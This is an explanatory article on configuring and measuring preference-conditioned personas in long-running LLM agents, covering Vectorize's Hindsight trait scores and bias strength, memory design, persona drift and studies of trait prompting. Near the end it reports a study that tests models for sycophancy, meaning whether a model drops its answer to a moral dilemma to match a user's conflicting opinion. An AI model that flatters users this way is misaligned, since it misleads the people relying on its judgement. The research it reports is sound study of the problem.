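# Preference-conditioned personas in long-running LLM agents: setting their strength and keeping them stable across sessions

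## What a preference-conditioned persona is

A large language model is a program that generates text from the text it receives. An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it use tools, keep notes and carry out tasks with many steps. Developers often give an agent a persona, meaning a character, a viewpoint and a manner. A preference-conditioned persona is meant to shape how the agent weighs evidence and what it concludes, as well as what it is called and how it talks. A sceptical agent and a trusting one may therefore give different advice based on the same facts.

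The developer writes the persona as a preference profile, usually a few numeric traits and a short text. Some designs add a bias strength (β), a number from 0 to 1 that sets how strongly the profile should influence the agent's reasoning. *Hindsight Is 20/20* (Latimer, Boschi and colleagues, 2025) presents Hindsight, a memory system that uses both β and scores from 1 to 5 for scepticism, literalism and empathy.

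### The parts of a long-running agent

The model receives text, returns a continuation, and retains nothing between calls. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who call the company's Claude models, describes the interface as stateless by default, so the caller sends the whole conversation again with every request. A beta feature lets Anthropic's servers store the conversation instead, for as little as five minutes after the last request, but the model itself still retains nothing.

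An agent that seems continuous across sessions is therefore made of separate parts. The harness is the software loop that builds each prompt, calls the model and runs the tools the model requests. It begins each prompt with a system prompt, a block of standing instructions. The persona anchor, the text that states the persona, usually goes there. A memory bank outside the model stores facts, past experiences and the profile. The memory bank can be simple. For example, Anthropic's *Memory tool* gives Claude a directory where it can create, read, update and delete files, which persist between conversations.

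A session is one continuous conversation or run. In a blog post that VentureBeat quoted, Anthropic wrote that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". Even within a session, the model may not see the full history, because its context window limits how much text it can take in at once. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* therefore separates the session from the context window. It stores the session as an append-only log of events outside both the model and the harness, so if a harness crashes, a new one can read the log and resume from the last event. When the history outgrows the window, the harness may use compaction, which replaces the history with a summary. Anthropic warns that choosing what to keep can cause failures, since it is hard to know which details later turns will need.

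The survey *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) counts an agent as long-running if stored state from earlier activity affects what it does. An agent that wakes once a day can therefore qualify, and running continuously is not enough if the agent's state is wiped between requests. Unless a developer has trained the sceptical persona into the model, it is present in a given call only if the harness has put it into that call's prompt.

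### Slant, and how to measure it

Adding a profile to the prompt may not meaningfully change an agent's answers. Slant is the measured difference that a profile makes to those answers when the facts stay the same. *Consistent but Biased* (Bai, Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured slant in a simulated surgery department, where seven agents discussed 20 published cases of spinal-cord compression in the neck. The agents that reported each case and assessed its risks produced their statements once, and the software replayed them word for word in every run. Only the prompts for the chair, who makes the decision, and the chair's deputy varied. With no persona, the chair chose to operate at once in 57% of runs, compared with 93% for an autocratic chair and 2% for an avoidant one.

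Those prompts spelled out rules of conduct, so part of the gap comes from following instructions, such as the autocratic chair's instruction to rule quickly. Bai and colleagues also tried a version closer to a trait profile, which described only the chair's temperament and didn't mention treatment or tests. The gap shrank but stayed large, with 77.5% for the autocratic chair and 15% for the avoidant one.

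Free-text advice is harder to score than rulings, so researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers against a rubric. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a judge mark checklist items as pass or fail, then converted the pass rate into a score from 1 to 5. Three people scored 100 pairs of answers with the same checklists. On single items, the judge agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.60 and 0.70 for judge and human, and 0.62 among the humans. But agreement was low on two items that matter for studying personas, whether an answer had the right tone and whether its style stayed consistent from turn to turn. Bai and colleagues note that judges also have known biases, including sensitivity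 to an answer's length and the order in which answers appear.

### Four things that can persist separately

When people say that an agent "stayed in character", they may mean that it kept its remembered facts, its name and identity, its tone, or its reasoning style. Remembered facts are what the agent can retrieve about past events and people. Its name and identity determine which character it speaks as. Tone covers register, warmth and turns of phrase. Reasoning style is how the agent weighs evidence, reads wording and reaches conclusions.

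Some designers already store the parts of a persona separately. The digital-twin system in *AI YOU Town* (2026), for example, keeps an anchor with separate entries for identity, speaking style, inferred values and recent commitments. Reasoning style is the hardest part to write down. One attempt is in *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026), whose ten personas include one that works quickly and by intuition, one that is methodical, one that decides with confidence and one that keeps seeking verification.

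Suppose a clinic has a purchasing agent called Marlow with the profile "sceptical, literal, detached". In March, a supplier writes that its new pump halves breakdowns. Marlow points out that the figure comes from the supplier's own six-week trial, asks for independent data and advises the clinic to wait. In September, after a hundred sessions and a change of model, another supplier makes the same kind of claim based on the same kind of trial. Marlow recalls the March decision correctly, signs with its own name and writes in the same clipped sentences: "Breakdowns fall by half. Price acceptable. Buy." It has kept its facts, name and tone but lost its scepticism, a change that a manager skimming the log would probably miss.

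If the manager asked Marlow whether it was sceptical, it might well answer yes. That answer would show recall, which is stating what the profile contains, but not enactment, which is deciding as the profile implies. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found a similar gap in tests. Models' descriptions of their own traits reliably revealed which persona the researchers had assigned, but their behaviour in tasks mostly did not.

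*Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (Yoshizawa and Kanai, 2026) is a philosophical paper on what makes an artificial agent the same self over time. It points out that two agents can share a persona but accumulate different memories, and that an agent can keep its history when its underlying model changes. The new model may use the same stored information differently, so Marlow could lose its scepticism even if all its files stayed the same. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) studied an agent named Paul whose harness had stopped resending the persona. The agent still had the conversation history but spoke of Paul as somebody else. Ji and colleagues report that models picked up the register of an assigned role more readily than its perspective, though they treat the register scores as descriptive because agreement on them was poor. Bai and colleagues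 cite an earlier experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5 in simulated tumour boards, where specialist role prompts changed the model's language but not its decisions.

Tone and reasoning are still hard to separate cleanly. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) bases its analysis on the assumption that an output splits into style and reasoning and that a persona affects only the style, though it concedes that the two are entangled in practice. The assumption fits best in mathematics and programming, where an automatic checker tests only whether the answer is right. It fits judgement calls badly. On the same evidence, a chair may operate at once in 93% of runs or in 2%, depending on the persona prompt, so the prompt is changing the decision as well as the tone. Tone can survive without the reasoning style, but a persona prompt can also change both.

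### The agent's preferences and the user's

The word "preference" has two meanings in this field, which causes a good deal of confusion. It can refer to an agent's own configured preferences, such as a leaning towards literal readings, or to what the agent remembers about its user's preferences, such as vegetarian food or short replies. "Persona" is also used for both the agent and the user. *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025) repeats a common division of the literature into role-playing, where the model takes on an assigned role, and personalization, where it adapts to the user's persona. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) likewise treats modelling the user and defining the agent's role as separate tasks.

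Most of the established tests concern the user. Ding and colleagues define a preference as a lasting statement of how the user wants the agent to behave. They describe PrefEval as a test of whether a model infers and follows such preferences across long conversations, and PersonaMem as a test of whether the agent keeps track of the user's changing persona. LoCoMo and LongMemEval, two widely used tests of long-term memory, measure whether an agent can recall and reason over facts spread across many sessions. In all of these tests, an answer is correct if it matches what the user said or wants, as *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) observes of existing benchmarks. A trusting agent and a sceptical agent could therefore both score full marks by remembering that the user is vegetarian and picking a suitable restaurant.

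The preferences in LongMemEval's "single-session-preference" category are the user's, not the agent's, so Hindsight's score there is not evidence that its persona works. Latimer and colleagues report 66.7% for their system, against 20% for the same model reading the raw history. They ran the benchmark with every trait at its neutral midpoint and β at 0.2, and explained that it tests factual recall rather than preference-conditioned reasoning.

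The user's preferences and the agent's sometimes overlap. If a user says "be blunter with me", that preference, once stored, works like part of the agent's persona. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* describes agents that act on a user's behalf by taking the user's profile as their role, so the two sets of preferences are the same. But when an agent has its own character, as Marlow does, remembering the user well doesn't show that its reasoning style is stable.

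### Why people want a stable persona, and why they may not

The most obvious reason to keep a persona stable is that it makes the agent's advice predictable. A clinic that relies on a sceptical purchasing agent may have stopped checking suppliers' claims itself. In entertainment, stability lets users recognise a character. According to *HEART-Bench* (2026), users need to see a stable personality and stable values in a character's choices.

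Auditing is another reason to keep a persona stable. Ding and colleagues include a persistent identity in their definition of an always-on agent so that people can hold the same agent accountable for what it did before an interruption. A stored profile can help an auditor explain an old decision, but only if the agent was reasoning by that profile when it made the decision. Teams of agents also need stability to keep their roles distinct. The simulated surgery department included a rehabilitation physician whose job was to argue for conservative care, and if that physician had started agreeing with everyone, nobody would have filled that role. Persona drift, a change in behaviour away from the configured persona as a conversation grows, can cause this even if nobody edits the profile.

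A persona also risks entrenching errors. In the surgery experiment, the three runs of a case gave the same ruling in 50% of cases when the chair had no persona and in 85% when the chair was autocratic. Agreement rose mainly because the autocratic persona pushed nearly every case toward surgery. If each run independently chooses surgery with a probability of 0.93, all three will choose it about 80% of the time (0.93³), whatever the patient's condition. Bai and colleagues put the full chance level of agreement at 81%, so most of the increase does not show that the chair became more reliable.

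Consistent rulings can hide an omission. In one case, a 75-year-old man had trouble walking, a compressed spinal cord in the neck, and brain scans consistent with hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid that can also impair walking. The chair without a persona reached three different conclusions in three runs. The autocratic chair chose neck surgery every time and never mentioned the hydrocephalus in its rulings. The man's real doctors had also operated on his neck first, but his walking kept getting worse over the following year, and they then fitted a shunt to drain the fluid. Memory can also entrench an error. Ding and colleagues warn that a summary written months ago can override fresh evidence simply because the retrieval software ranks it higher.

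A developer will usually want an agent's way of weighing evidence to last while its conclusions stay open to new facts. Latimer and colleagues state this aim for Hindsight, which is meant to keep perspectives stable while letting beliefs change. To achieve it, the developer has to set the strength of the persona and check that its style lasts. Setting the strength is difficult because a β of 0.7 has no fixed meaning until somebody measures the slant it produces in a particular model. Checking the style is difficult because an intact profile in the memory bank shows only that the description has survived.

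## Writing the profile and its strength into the prompt

Hindsight, from the company Vectorize, is the best-known persona design with an explicit strength setting. The version that Latimer and colleagues published in December 2025 combines scores for scepticism (S), literalism (L) and empathy (E) with a bias strength (β) in a single profile, Θ = (S, L, E, β). The sceptical, literal and detached Marlow would have the profile (5, 5, 1, β) if each trait were set to the end of its five-point scale, with β still to be chosen.

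High scepticism should make an agent examine the quality of evidence and hesitate over unsupported claims. High literalism should make it attend to exact wording, whereas low literalism lets it infer what somebody probably meant. High empathy should affect both its reasoning style, by making it consider feelings and relationships, and its tone, by making its language supportive and face-saving. The scores are ordered, so 4 means more scepticism than 3, but the design does not ensure that the step from 3 to 4 is the same size as the step from 4 to 5.

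Hindsight keeps these numbers in the memory bank, together with the agent's name and a short first-person background. An operation called reflect passes them to the model when somebody asks the agent for a judgement.

### From four numbers to an answer

Suppose the clinic asks Marlow whether to buy the pump that supposedly halves breakdowns. Hindsight first runs parallel searches for memories with a similar meaning, the same keywords, or links to the same people or things. If the question mentions a time, it also searches by date. It then merges the ranked lists, giving each memory 1/(60 + rank) points for every list it appears in. A memory at the top of two lists scores 2/61, twice as much as one at the top of a single list. A small model reorders the leading candidates, and Hindsight keeps as many as fit within the caller's length limit.

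This retrieval step uses the memory bank, the question and the length limit, but not the profile, so a trusting agent and a sceptical agent with identical banks would receive the same memories. Their banks may diverge, though, because Hindsight also stores the opinions an agent forms and retrieves them for later questions. If Marlow forms a harsh opinion of a supplier at β = 1 and the developer then lowers β to 0, the opinion stays in the bank.

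Next, Hindsight turns the numbers into a sentence. Latimer and colleagues give an example for a profile at the trusting end of the scale, "You are generally trusting, interpret language flexibly, and are highly empathetic". Marlow's equivalent might be "You are highly sceptical, read language literally and are emotionally detached". Hindsight puts this sentence into the system prompt with the agent's name and background. The model receives the system prompt and the retrieved memories, then writes an answer and any new opinions.

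The profile therefore affects the model only through the prompt text. Hindsight doesn't retrain the model or change its internal states, and no later step checks the answer against the scores and corrects it. If the model doesn't follow the sentence about scepticism, Marlow won't be sceptical, however high its scepticism score in the bank.

### What β changes

β looks like a multiplier, as if an agent at 0.5 would be half as slanted as the same agent at 1. But no equation in the paper connects β to behaviour. Instead, β selects wording that plays the profile up or down. Latimer and colleagues describe three levels, which the table sets beside wording that a developer might write for Marlow.

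| β | What the system prompt does | Invented wording for Marlow |
|---|---|---|
| About 0 | Emphasises objectivity and plays down the style | "Judge the pump on the evidence. Your usual manner should not affect your conclusion." |
| About 0.5 | Balances neutrality with the profile | "Weigh the evidence fairly, and let your scepticism inform your view." |
| About 1 | Encourages stronger, more opinionated language that fits the profile | "Take a firm view that reflects your scepticism." |

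The wording in the last column is invented because the paper doesn't print the original. Its appendix gives prompts for extracting facts, for summarising what the bank holds about a person or thing, and for judging benchmark answers. The only prompt about opinions is used after the model has written its answer, to find the judgements in that answer and rewrite them in the first person. It contains neither the trait scores nor β. The code that Latimer and colleagues released may contain the missing text, but a reader of the paper alone can't reproduce the three levels or tell whether β = 0.7 has its own wording. If the software has only three versions of the text, β only selects among them, and changing it from 0.6 to 0.65 may have no effect.

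Setting β to 0 may not fully remove the persona's influence, because the system prompt, as the paper describes it, always includes the sentence about the agent's traits. A highly sceptical agent's prompt would still describe it that way while also telling it to be objective, and the instruction may not fully cancel the description. Latimer and colleagues call reasoning at this setting "primarily fact-based", which is easier to defend than "purely evidence-based", the phrase used in *Reflect*, an early page of Vectorize's documentation. A developer who wants no influence from a persona would do better to leave it out of the prompt, along with any opinions the agent formed under it.

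At high values of β, more opinionated language might make an agent sound surer without changing its decisions. Suppose Marlow writes "I would wait for independent data" at β = 0.5 and "Do not buy this pump" at β = 1. In both cases, the clinic doesn't buy the pump. To find out whether β changes slant as well as tone, a tester would have to hold the memories fixed, as Bai and colleagues did with their case reports, and count the decisions at several values of β. Latimer and colleagues report no such test.

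β also overlaps with the traits. Scepticism of 5 at moderate strength may produce much the same behaviour as scepticism of 4 at full strength, in which case a developer could reach one result by two routes and never know which number was responsible. And if every trait sits at the neutral midpoint, there is hardly any style for β to play up.

### The remote-work example

To show what a profile is supposed to do, Latimer and colleagues describe two agents that receive the same facts about remote work. The first is trusting, flexible and empathetic, with scores of 1, 2 and 5. It gives more weight to autonomy and concludes that remote work is a net positive because it saves commuting time and allows self-directed work. The second has scores of 5, 5 and 1, the same as Marlow's. It gives more weight to accountability and concludes that remote work puts consistent performance at risk because structure,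 oversight and shared routines become harder to maintain.

This example is an illustration rather than an experiment. The paper doesn't list the facts the agents received, name the model that answered or give a value for β, and it includes no agent with a neutral profile for comparison. All three traits change at once, so even real answers like these couldn't show which trait caused the difference. Vectorize's early documentation justifies the reflect step partly on the ground that a model without a profile answers "Should we adopt remote work?" differently each time. Showing that a profile reduces that variation would take repeated runs, not one answer from each agent.

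The example's history is another reason for caution. A copy of the early documentation from 5 December 2025 contains a version written when Hindsight used different traits. There, an agent with low openness and high conscientiousness concludes that "Remote work lacks the structure and accountability needed for consistent performance". The paper uses the same sentence when it first introduces the example, but attributes it to high scepticism, high literalism and low empathy. It is much more likely that somebody reused the sentence than that a model produced it under both sets of traits.

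The sentence suited the old traits better, since a conscientious person might well care about structure. By the paper's definition, a sceptic is reluctant to accept unsupported statements, and "remote work lacks accountability" is unsupported. The sceptic in the current edition of Vectorize's *Reflect* is more convincing. It asks for productivity figures, warns that anecdotes may not translate into measurable results, and doesn't reach a verdict on remote work.

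An agent that doubts every claim in favour of remote work and accepts every claim against it is biased rather than sceptical. A fair test of a sceptical persona would include equally weak claims on both sides and check that the agent questions both. For Marlow, that would mean giving it a competitor's flimsy report that the pump breaks down often and the supplier's flimsy report that it doesn't.

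### How the strength setting disappeared

Hindsight had a strength setting before it had its three traits. In the documentation from early December 2025, a developer scored an agent from 0 to 1 on each of the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). A sixth number, bias_strength, set how much those traits should influence the agent's reasoning.

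The recommended strengths were close together. Vectorize's *Memory Bank* suggested 0.4 for customer support, 0.5 for a research assistant, 0.6 for a code reviewer or risk analyst, and 0.7 for a creative writer. Vectorize's *Reflect*, a programming guide from the same period, used 0.7 for a cautious financial adviser and predicted that it would probably emphasise the risks when asked about cryptocurrency. Vectorize described the effect of the setting only at 0, 0.5 and 1, so developers could not tell how lowering a code reviewer from 0.6 to 0.5 would change it. By default, bias_strength and all five traits were set to 0.5, which gave the agent an average temperament, moderately expressed.

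The December paper replaced the Big Five with scepticism, literalism and empathy but kept the strength setting, now as β. Latimer explained the change of traits in a March 2026 post, *How We Built Disposition-Aware Agents That Actually Think Differently*. Vectorize had found that almost everything it needed from the Big Five came down to how readily an agent accepts a claim, how far it goes beyond the exact words and how much it considers people's feelings. Latimer also preferred whole numbers to decimals, because a score of 4 is easier to discuss than the difference between 0.73 and 0.76, and because fewer possible settings should mean fewer strange behaviours. The same reasoning would count against β, but the post doesn't mention β.

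By then, Vectorize had probably removed β. In Vectorize's *Memory Banks*, the sample configuration for version 0.3 has the three whole-number traits but no bias strength, although a sample can leave out an optional setting. Vectorize's *Changelog* is meant to cover changes that users would notice. Its entries from version 0.1.2 to version 0.4.14 include neither the removal of β nor a reason for it.

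The March post, the later paper and the current documentation don't explain why β was removed. Its stated purpose was to control how strongly the profile shaped the agent's opinions, so it may have become unnecessary when Vectorize got rid of the separate store of opinions. *Hindsight Technical Research Report* (2026), an outside analysis of the source code, reports that this store was gone by March 2026. But β seems to have gone before the store did. The sample configuration for version 0.3 already lacked β, while Vectorize's announcement of version 0.4.0, *Agent memory that learns*, treats opinions as part of version 0.3.0.

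That later paper, *HINDSIGHT* (Latimer, Boschi and colleagues, 2026), appeared in July 2026. It describes a profile of three traits that "together control how strongly the bank's accumulated beliefs shape the response". This sounds like the function of β, but the description of the profile gives no rule for combining the traits. A developer who wants Marlow's existing beliefs to count for less can't tell which score to change, and changing any of them would also alter Marlow's character. The November 2026 documentation has the same three traits and no β.

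A developer can still make a rough substitute by moving every score towards the midpoint. Marlow at full strength is (5, 5, 1), a milder Marlow is (4, 4, 2), and (3, 3, 3) is neutral. This gives three settings, which may be at least as many as β had in practice. The method works badly for a profile such as (5, 4, 3), where one step towards the midpoint leaves some scepticism but removes the literalism.

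### Numbers in place of sentences

The way the profile reaches the model has also changed. The 2025 paper turned the scores into a sentence. The code in Latimer's post puts them into the system prompt as a line of plain metadata, "Disposition: skepticism=5, literalism=4, empathy=2", and the outside analysis of the source code describes the same kind of line. Latimer argues that long blocks of instructions bloat the prompt, easily conflict with task instructions and become unmanageable when a company runs dozens of personas. Latimer thinks current models pick up cues well enough that the numbers alone will change how they search, how cautious they are and how they word their conclusions.

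A line of numbers is easier to maintain, but the model has to infer more from it. The line omits the top of the scale, which is 5, and the meaning of literalism. The labels can also confuse people. Vectorize uses the phrase "at face value" to describe both how a trusting agent accepts information and how a literal agent takes things. Marlow, which is both sceptical and literal, would have to doubt the supplier's claim and also take it at face value. The sensible reading is that literalism concerns what the words mean and scepticism concerns whether they are true. A developer could add one sentence explaining this distinction, since "literalism=5" doesn't include it.

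Vectorize's recommended scores also vary. Latimer suggests scepticism of 3 for a legal assistant, while the current documentation suggests 5 for legal analysis. For customer support, the recommended empathy is 4 in the post and 5 in the documentation. These differences do little harm if developers treat the scores as starting points, but they suggest that Vectorize chose the scores by judgement rather than by measuring their effects. Latimer is similarly informal about tuning, advising developers to start with every trait at 3 and change one at a time, and saying they will "feel the difference within a few queries".

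### Whether a sceptical agent checks more

Version 0.4.0 turned reflect into a loop in which the model decides what to look up. It can search summaries that users have chosen to keep, then knowledge that Hindsight has consolidated automatically, then the raw facts. The loop can run for up to ten rounds, according to the current documentation. Latimer claims that higher scepticism leads to more searches, more verification steps and longer chains of reasoning, and that no rule in the code requires this. The post gives no counts to support the company's claim.

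In Latimer's example, two agents answer from the same memory bank when someone asks whether a team is ready for next week's product launch. The first, with scepticism of 2, literalism of 2 and empathy of 4, says things look on track and suggests checking in with a colleague who feels stretched. The second, with scores of 5, 4 and 2, reports that two of the five items on the launch checklist are still open, including the final quality check, which has had no update for three days. If a real system produced these answers, the contrast would be more worrying than the one about remote work, because the trusting agent leaves out the open items, which the person asking needs to know about.

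The product-launch example also shows that a profile can now affect retrieval, which it didn't in the 2025 design. In the new loop, a sceptical agent may look for different memories, so two agents can disagree because they have read different things. To measure slant, a tester would have to give both agents the same fixed set of memories. The tester could then let the agents search freely and count the searches as a separate result. These searches are easy to track because Hindsight can return a record of every tool call. Running the same questions many times with scepticism at 1 and at 5, and nothing else changed, would be enough to check Latimer's claim for a given model.

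Whatever the scores are, the software requires the agent to gather evidence before it answers, and the agent checks any out-of-date consolidated knowledge against the raw facts. Version 1.1.0 added an experimental mode that searches all the layers at once and uses a separate decision model to judge whether the evidence is sufficient, which leaves fewer choices for the main model's scepticism to influence. A tester who found no difference between a trusting and a sceptical agent would need to know which mode was running before concluding that the trait has no effect.

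### Missions and directives

Developers can supplement the trait scores with two kinds of written instruction. One is the mission, a free-text account of who the agent is and what it cares about. Vectorize's sample mission describes a senior software architect who should prefer simplicity to cutting-edge technology, a preference that none of the three traits covers. A mission can also explain how a trait should apply. Marlow's could call for scepticism about suppliers' figures but not about nurses' reports of broken pumps.

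Hindsight has separate missions for reflecting, extracting facts from conversations and consolidating those facts. A persona belongs in the reflection mission. If a developer wrote "distrust suppliers" into the extraction mission, the bank might record a supplier's claims selectively or in a hostile way. Later answers would then depend on distorted records, and changing Marlow's profile wouldn't repair them.

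The other kind of instruction is the directive, a rule such as "Never make medical diagnoses". Vectorize treats a trait as a tendency that an agent may occasionally depart from, but an agent must follow a directive exactly. According to the outside analysis of the code, Hindsight enforces directives by wording them more strongly than traits. A model can still break a directive, since it is only text in a prompt. Citations have firmer protection because the software checks that an agent cites only memories it retrieved.

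A directive can also be missing when a developer expects it, because a tagged directive applies only to requests that carry a matching tag. Suppose the clinic writes a rule that Marlow must never recommend a purchase based on a supplier's own trial, and tags it "purchasing". If another program sends Marlow a question about pumps without that tag, Marlow will answer without the rule. The clinic can avoid this by leaving the rule untagged, which applies it to every request, or by using a setting that applies every active directive. In version 0.10.0, Vectorize added a way to see the exact prompt before sending it, so the clinic can also check whether the rule is included.

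With β gone, choosing between these forms of text has become another rough way to set a persona's strength. A developer who finds that "skepticism=5" has too little effect can write into the mission that Marlow should be wary of suppliers' own trials. If that is still too weak, the developer can turn it into a directive. Each step will probably make the behaviour more dependable, but will also make it narrower. The directive ought to prevent Marlow's mistaken purchase in September, but it wouldn't cover a university trial that the supplier had paid for, which a sceptical buyer would also question.

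## How stronger wording changes answers and accuracy

Stronger trait wording in a prompt, such as "extremely sceptical" instead of "sceptical", usually makes a model express the trait more strongly when it describes itself or writes in character. It changes the model's decisions much less reliably, and some personas also make models less accurate. Researchers have tested the effect of stronger wording since 2023, mostly with the Big Five traits rather than Hindsight's three.

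### Nine levels of a trait

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, set the strength of a trait by combining adjectives with qualifiers. They extended an established list of trait adjectives, arranged in opposed pairs such as "silent" and "talkative", to 104 entries. For extraversion, the prompts ranged from describing somebody as extremely silent and extremely unenergetic at the lowest level to extremely talkative and extremely energetic at the highest. Milder qualifiers, such as "very" and "a bit", filled the steps between, giving nine levels for each trait.

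The model then rated 300 statements about itself on a five-point scale, each in a separate call so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones. Serapio-García and colleagues tested 12 models this way, including versions of PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral and GPT. In 11 of the 12, the Spearman correlation between the requested level and the resulting score averaged at least 0.80.

A Spearman correlation compares only the order of two sets of numbers, so it equals 1 if every higher level produces a higher score, however uneven the steps. Scores of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 4.8 at four successive levels would give a perfect correlation, even though nearly all the change came at the last step. The result therefore shows that "very" is stronger than "a bit", but not that the nine levels are evenly spaced.

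The range of the scores also differed greatly between models. From the lowest level to the highest, the median score shifted by an average of 3.67 points out of a possible 4 in Flan-PaLM 540B, the largest model of known size, but by only 0.78 in Mistral 7B Instruct. A developer who moves a persona to a new model therefore can't assume that the same phrases will give it the same strength.

Control weakened when the prompt set all five traits at once. With instructions about agreeableness alone, Flan-PaLM 8B's median agreeableness score went from 2.37 to 4.12, but with instructions about all five traits, it went only from 2.88 to 3.52. Scores for Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o still shifted by at least 2.5 points on average. A profile that sets three traits together, such as Marlow's, could have the same problem on a small model.

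Serapio-García and colleagues also had four of the larger models write social media posts in character, then scored the posts with software that estimates personality from text. The average correlation between the requested trait level and the estimated one was between 0.68 and 0.82, depending on the model. When Flan-PaLM 540B played an extremely neurotic character, for example, its most frequent words included "hate", "depressed" and "nervous". This is good evidence that tone shifts by degrees as the wording gets stronger. It is weaker evidence about reasoning style, because a post about one's day doesn't require weighing evidence.

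### Newer models and numeric scales

Later work has mostly confirmed that prompts can move questionnaire scores. *MindShift* (2025) reports that strongly worded prompts moved large instruction-tuned models' scores on the MMPI, a clinical personality inventory, in the expected direction at least 95% of the time. The size of each change is less predictable. *Profile-LLM* (2025), which refined prompts over several rounds to bring out a trait, found that openness, extraversion and neuroticism rose steadily. Agreeableness and conscientiousness rose quickly and then levelled off, probably because the models already scored high on both.

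A developer may prefer numbers to adverbs, as Vectorize did. In *Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts*, Cho and Cheong (2025) gave models a definition of each trait and a number for its intensity. In one experiment, they raised one trait from 0 to 90 in steps of 10 and held the other four at 50. The requested number and the questionnaire score usually correlated above 0.85, this time on a measure that also depends on how evenly the scores are spaced. The method sometimes failed badly, however. With the simplest prompt, for example, Llama 3 8B's openness score on one questionnaire tended to fall slightly as the requested number rose.

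Cho and Cheong then had pairs of agents with different profiles hold 20-turn conversations about subjects such as travel and music. Three LLM judges read each conversation and decided which agent showed more of a given trait, or whether the two were similar. Guessing would score about 33%, and the judges scored 35% to 47%, depending on the judge and the model. Since the profiles were random, some pairs may have been too alike to tell apart, but the result is still weak given how closely the agents' questionnaire scores followed their settings.

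The difference is easier to understand if the questionnaire partly tests how well the agent reads its prompt. A prompt that calls an agent outgoing and energetic almost supplies the answer to a question about whether the agent is outgoing. A high score on the questionnaire shows that the agent can recall its description, whereas the conversations came closer to testing whether it behaves that way.

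Cho and Cheong also compared scales that ended at 10, 25, 50 and 100. Models usually matched the requested profile best on the 10-point scale, which fits Latimer's preference for a few whole numbers. Each level can also have its own description. *SAC* (2025) uses a separate set of adjectives for each of five levels of 16 traits, so that a model doesn't have to interpret a bare 3.

### Telling agents to favour what they already believe

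Confirmation bias has more to do with evidence than a trait such as extraversion does. It is the tendency to accept information that supports one's view and discount information that contradicts it. *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (Chuang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) induced this bias at two strengths. The weaker instruction made an agent "more likely to believe" supporting information and less likely to believe contradicting information. The stronger one told the agent to believe only supporting information and "completely dismiss" anything that contradicted its beliefs. A third group of agents received neither instruction.

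Each simulation had ten GPT-3.5 agents with different backgrounds and initial opinions spread evenly from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement). They discussed a subject with a known answer, such as whether global warming is a conspiracy. At each of 100 steps, one agent wrote a tweet, another read it and reacted, and a separate model scored the reaction. Chuang and colleagues tested 15 subjects, each with a false and a true version of the claim. They measured diversity as the standard deviation of the ten final opinions, which is 0 when all agents hold the same opinion. The initial opinions had a standard deviation of 1.49.

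| Instruction | Final diversity, false claim | Final diversity, true claim |
|---|---|---|
| No confirmation bias | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Weak | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Strong | 1.24 | 1.52 |

These figures are for agents that kept a full record of what they had read and written. The pattern was the same for agents that kept a running summary instead, for GPT-4 and Vicuna, and for groups of 20 agents.

Diversity clearly varied with the strength of the wording. But the final figure of 1.52 is almost the same as the starting one, so the strong instruction probably kept the agents from changing their answers rather than driving them further apart.

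Average opinion on false claims ended at −1.33 without the instruction, −0.96 with the weak version and −0.90 with the strong one. Going from weak to strong raised diversity by 0.37 but moved the average by only 0.06, so measuring only the average could make the two instructions look interchangeable. The average also stayed well below zero with the strong version. Even when told to dismiss contrary information, the agents as a group still followed the model's own leaning and moved towards the truth.

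The two instructions differ in kind as well as strength. An agent that discounts unwelcome evidence can still change its mind if it sees enough of it, but an agent that obeys an instruction to dismiss all such evidence can't. Marlow could have the same problem if a developer strengthened "be wary of suppliers' figures" to "never believe suppliers' figures". It would then ignore a supplier's sound trials as well as the flimsy ones, making its conclusions less open to new facts.

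More recently, *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) had models respond to messages as a neutral social media user or as one with left- or right-leaning views. The neutral persona generally didn't endorse messages that relied on persuasion techniques. Partisan personas made endorsement more polarised, especially for those messages.

This isn't enough to establish motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence by whether one likes its conclusion, because a model playing a partisan should endorse partisan messages. A stricter test would use data with a known correct reading, which favours the left in half the cases and the right in the other half. If a left-leaning persona misread the data more often when the correct reading favoured the right, and a right-leaning persona did the reverse, the persona would be distorting the model's reasoning. Running the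 same cases with an added instruction to ignore politics would show whether the instruction reduces these errors.

### Whether self-descriptions predict behaviour

If questionnaire scores predicted decisions, a developer could use them to set a persona's strength. *The Personality Illusion* tested whether they do in 12 instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In one experiment, the models received an agreeable persona and then took a sycophancy test. Each model answered a moral dilemma, saw it again with a user's conflicting opinion, and could keep or change its answer. In another experiment, the models received a persona with strong self-control and played a card game in which turning over more cards meant taking more risk.

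*The Personality Illusion* then used the results to predict whether a model had received the persona. The coefficients for self-reported agreeableness were about 3.6 to 4.4, depending on the persona's wording. Those for sycophancy were between −0.05 and 0.32, where 0 means that the behaviour doesn't help the prediction. The self-control persona showed the same gap, with coefficients of 2.2 to 2.9 for the questionnaire and −0.14 to 0.20 for the card game. It also had unintended effects on other scores. Models with that persona described themselves as less agreeable and less open, and their conscientiousness scores predicted the persona more strongly than their self-control scores did.

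The test may have been too demanding, because an agreeable person can be kind and still hold to a moral view, and broad traits predict specific acts poorly in humans too. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), from much the same research group, addressed this objection by replacing general statements about character with questions about the task itself, such as whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in a particular game. They tested 11 models on risk-taking, sycophancy, honesty about confidence, and implicit bias.

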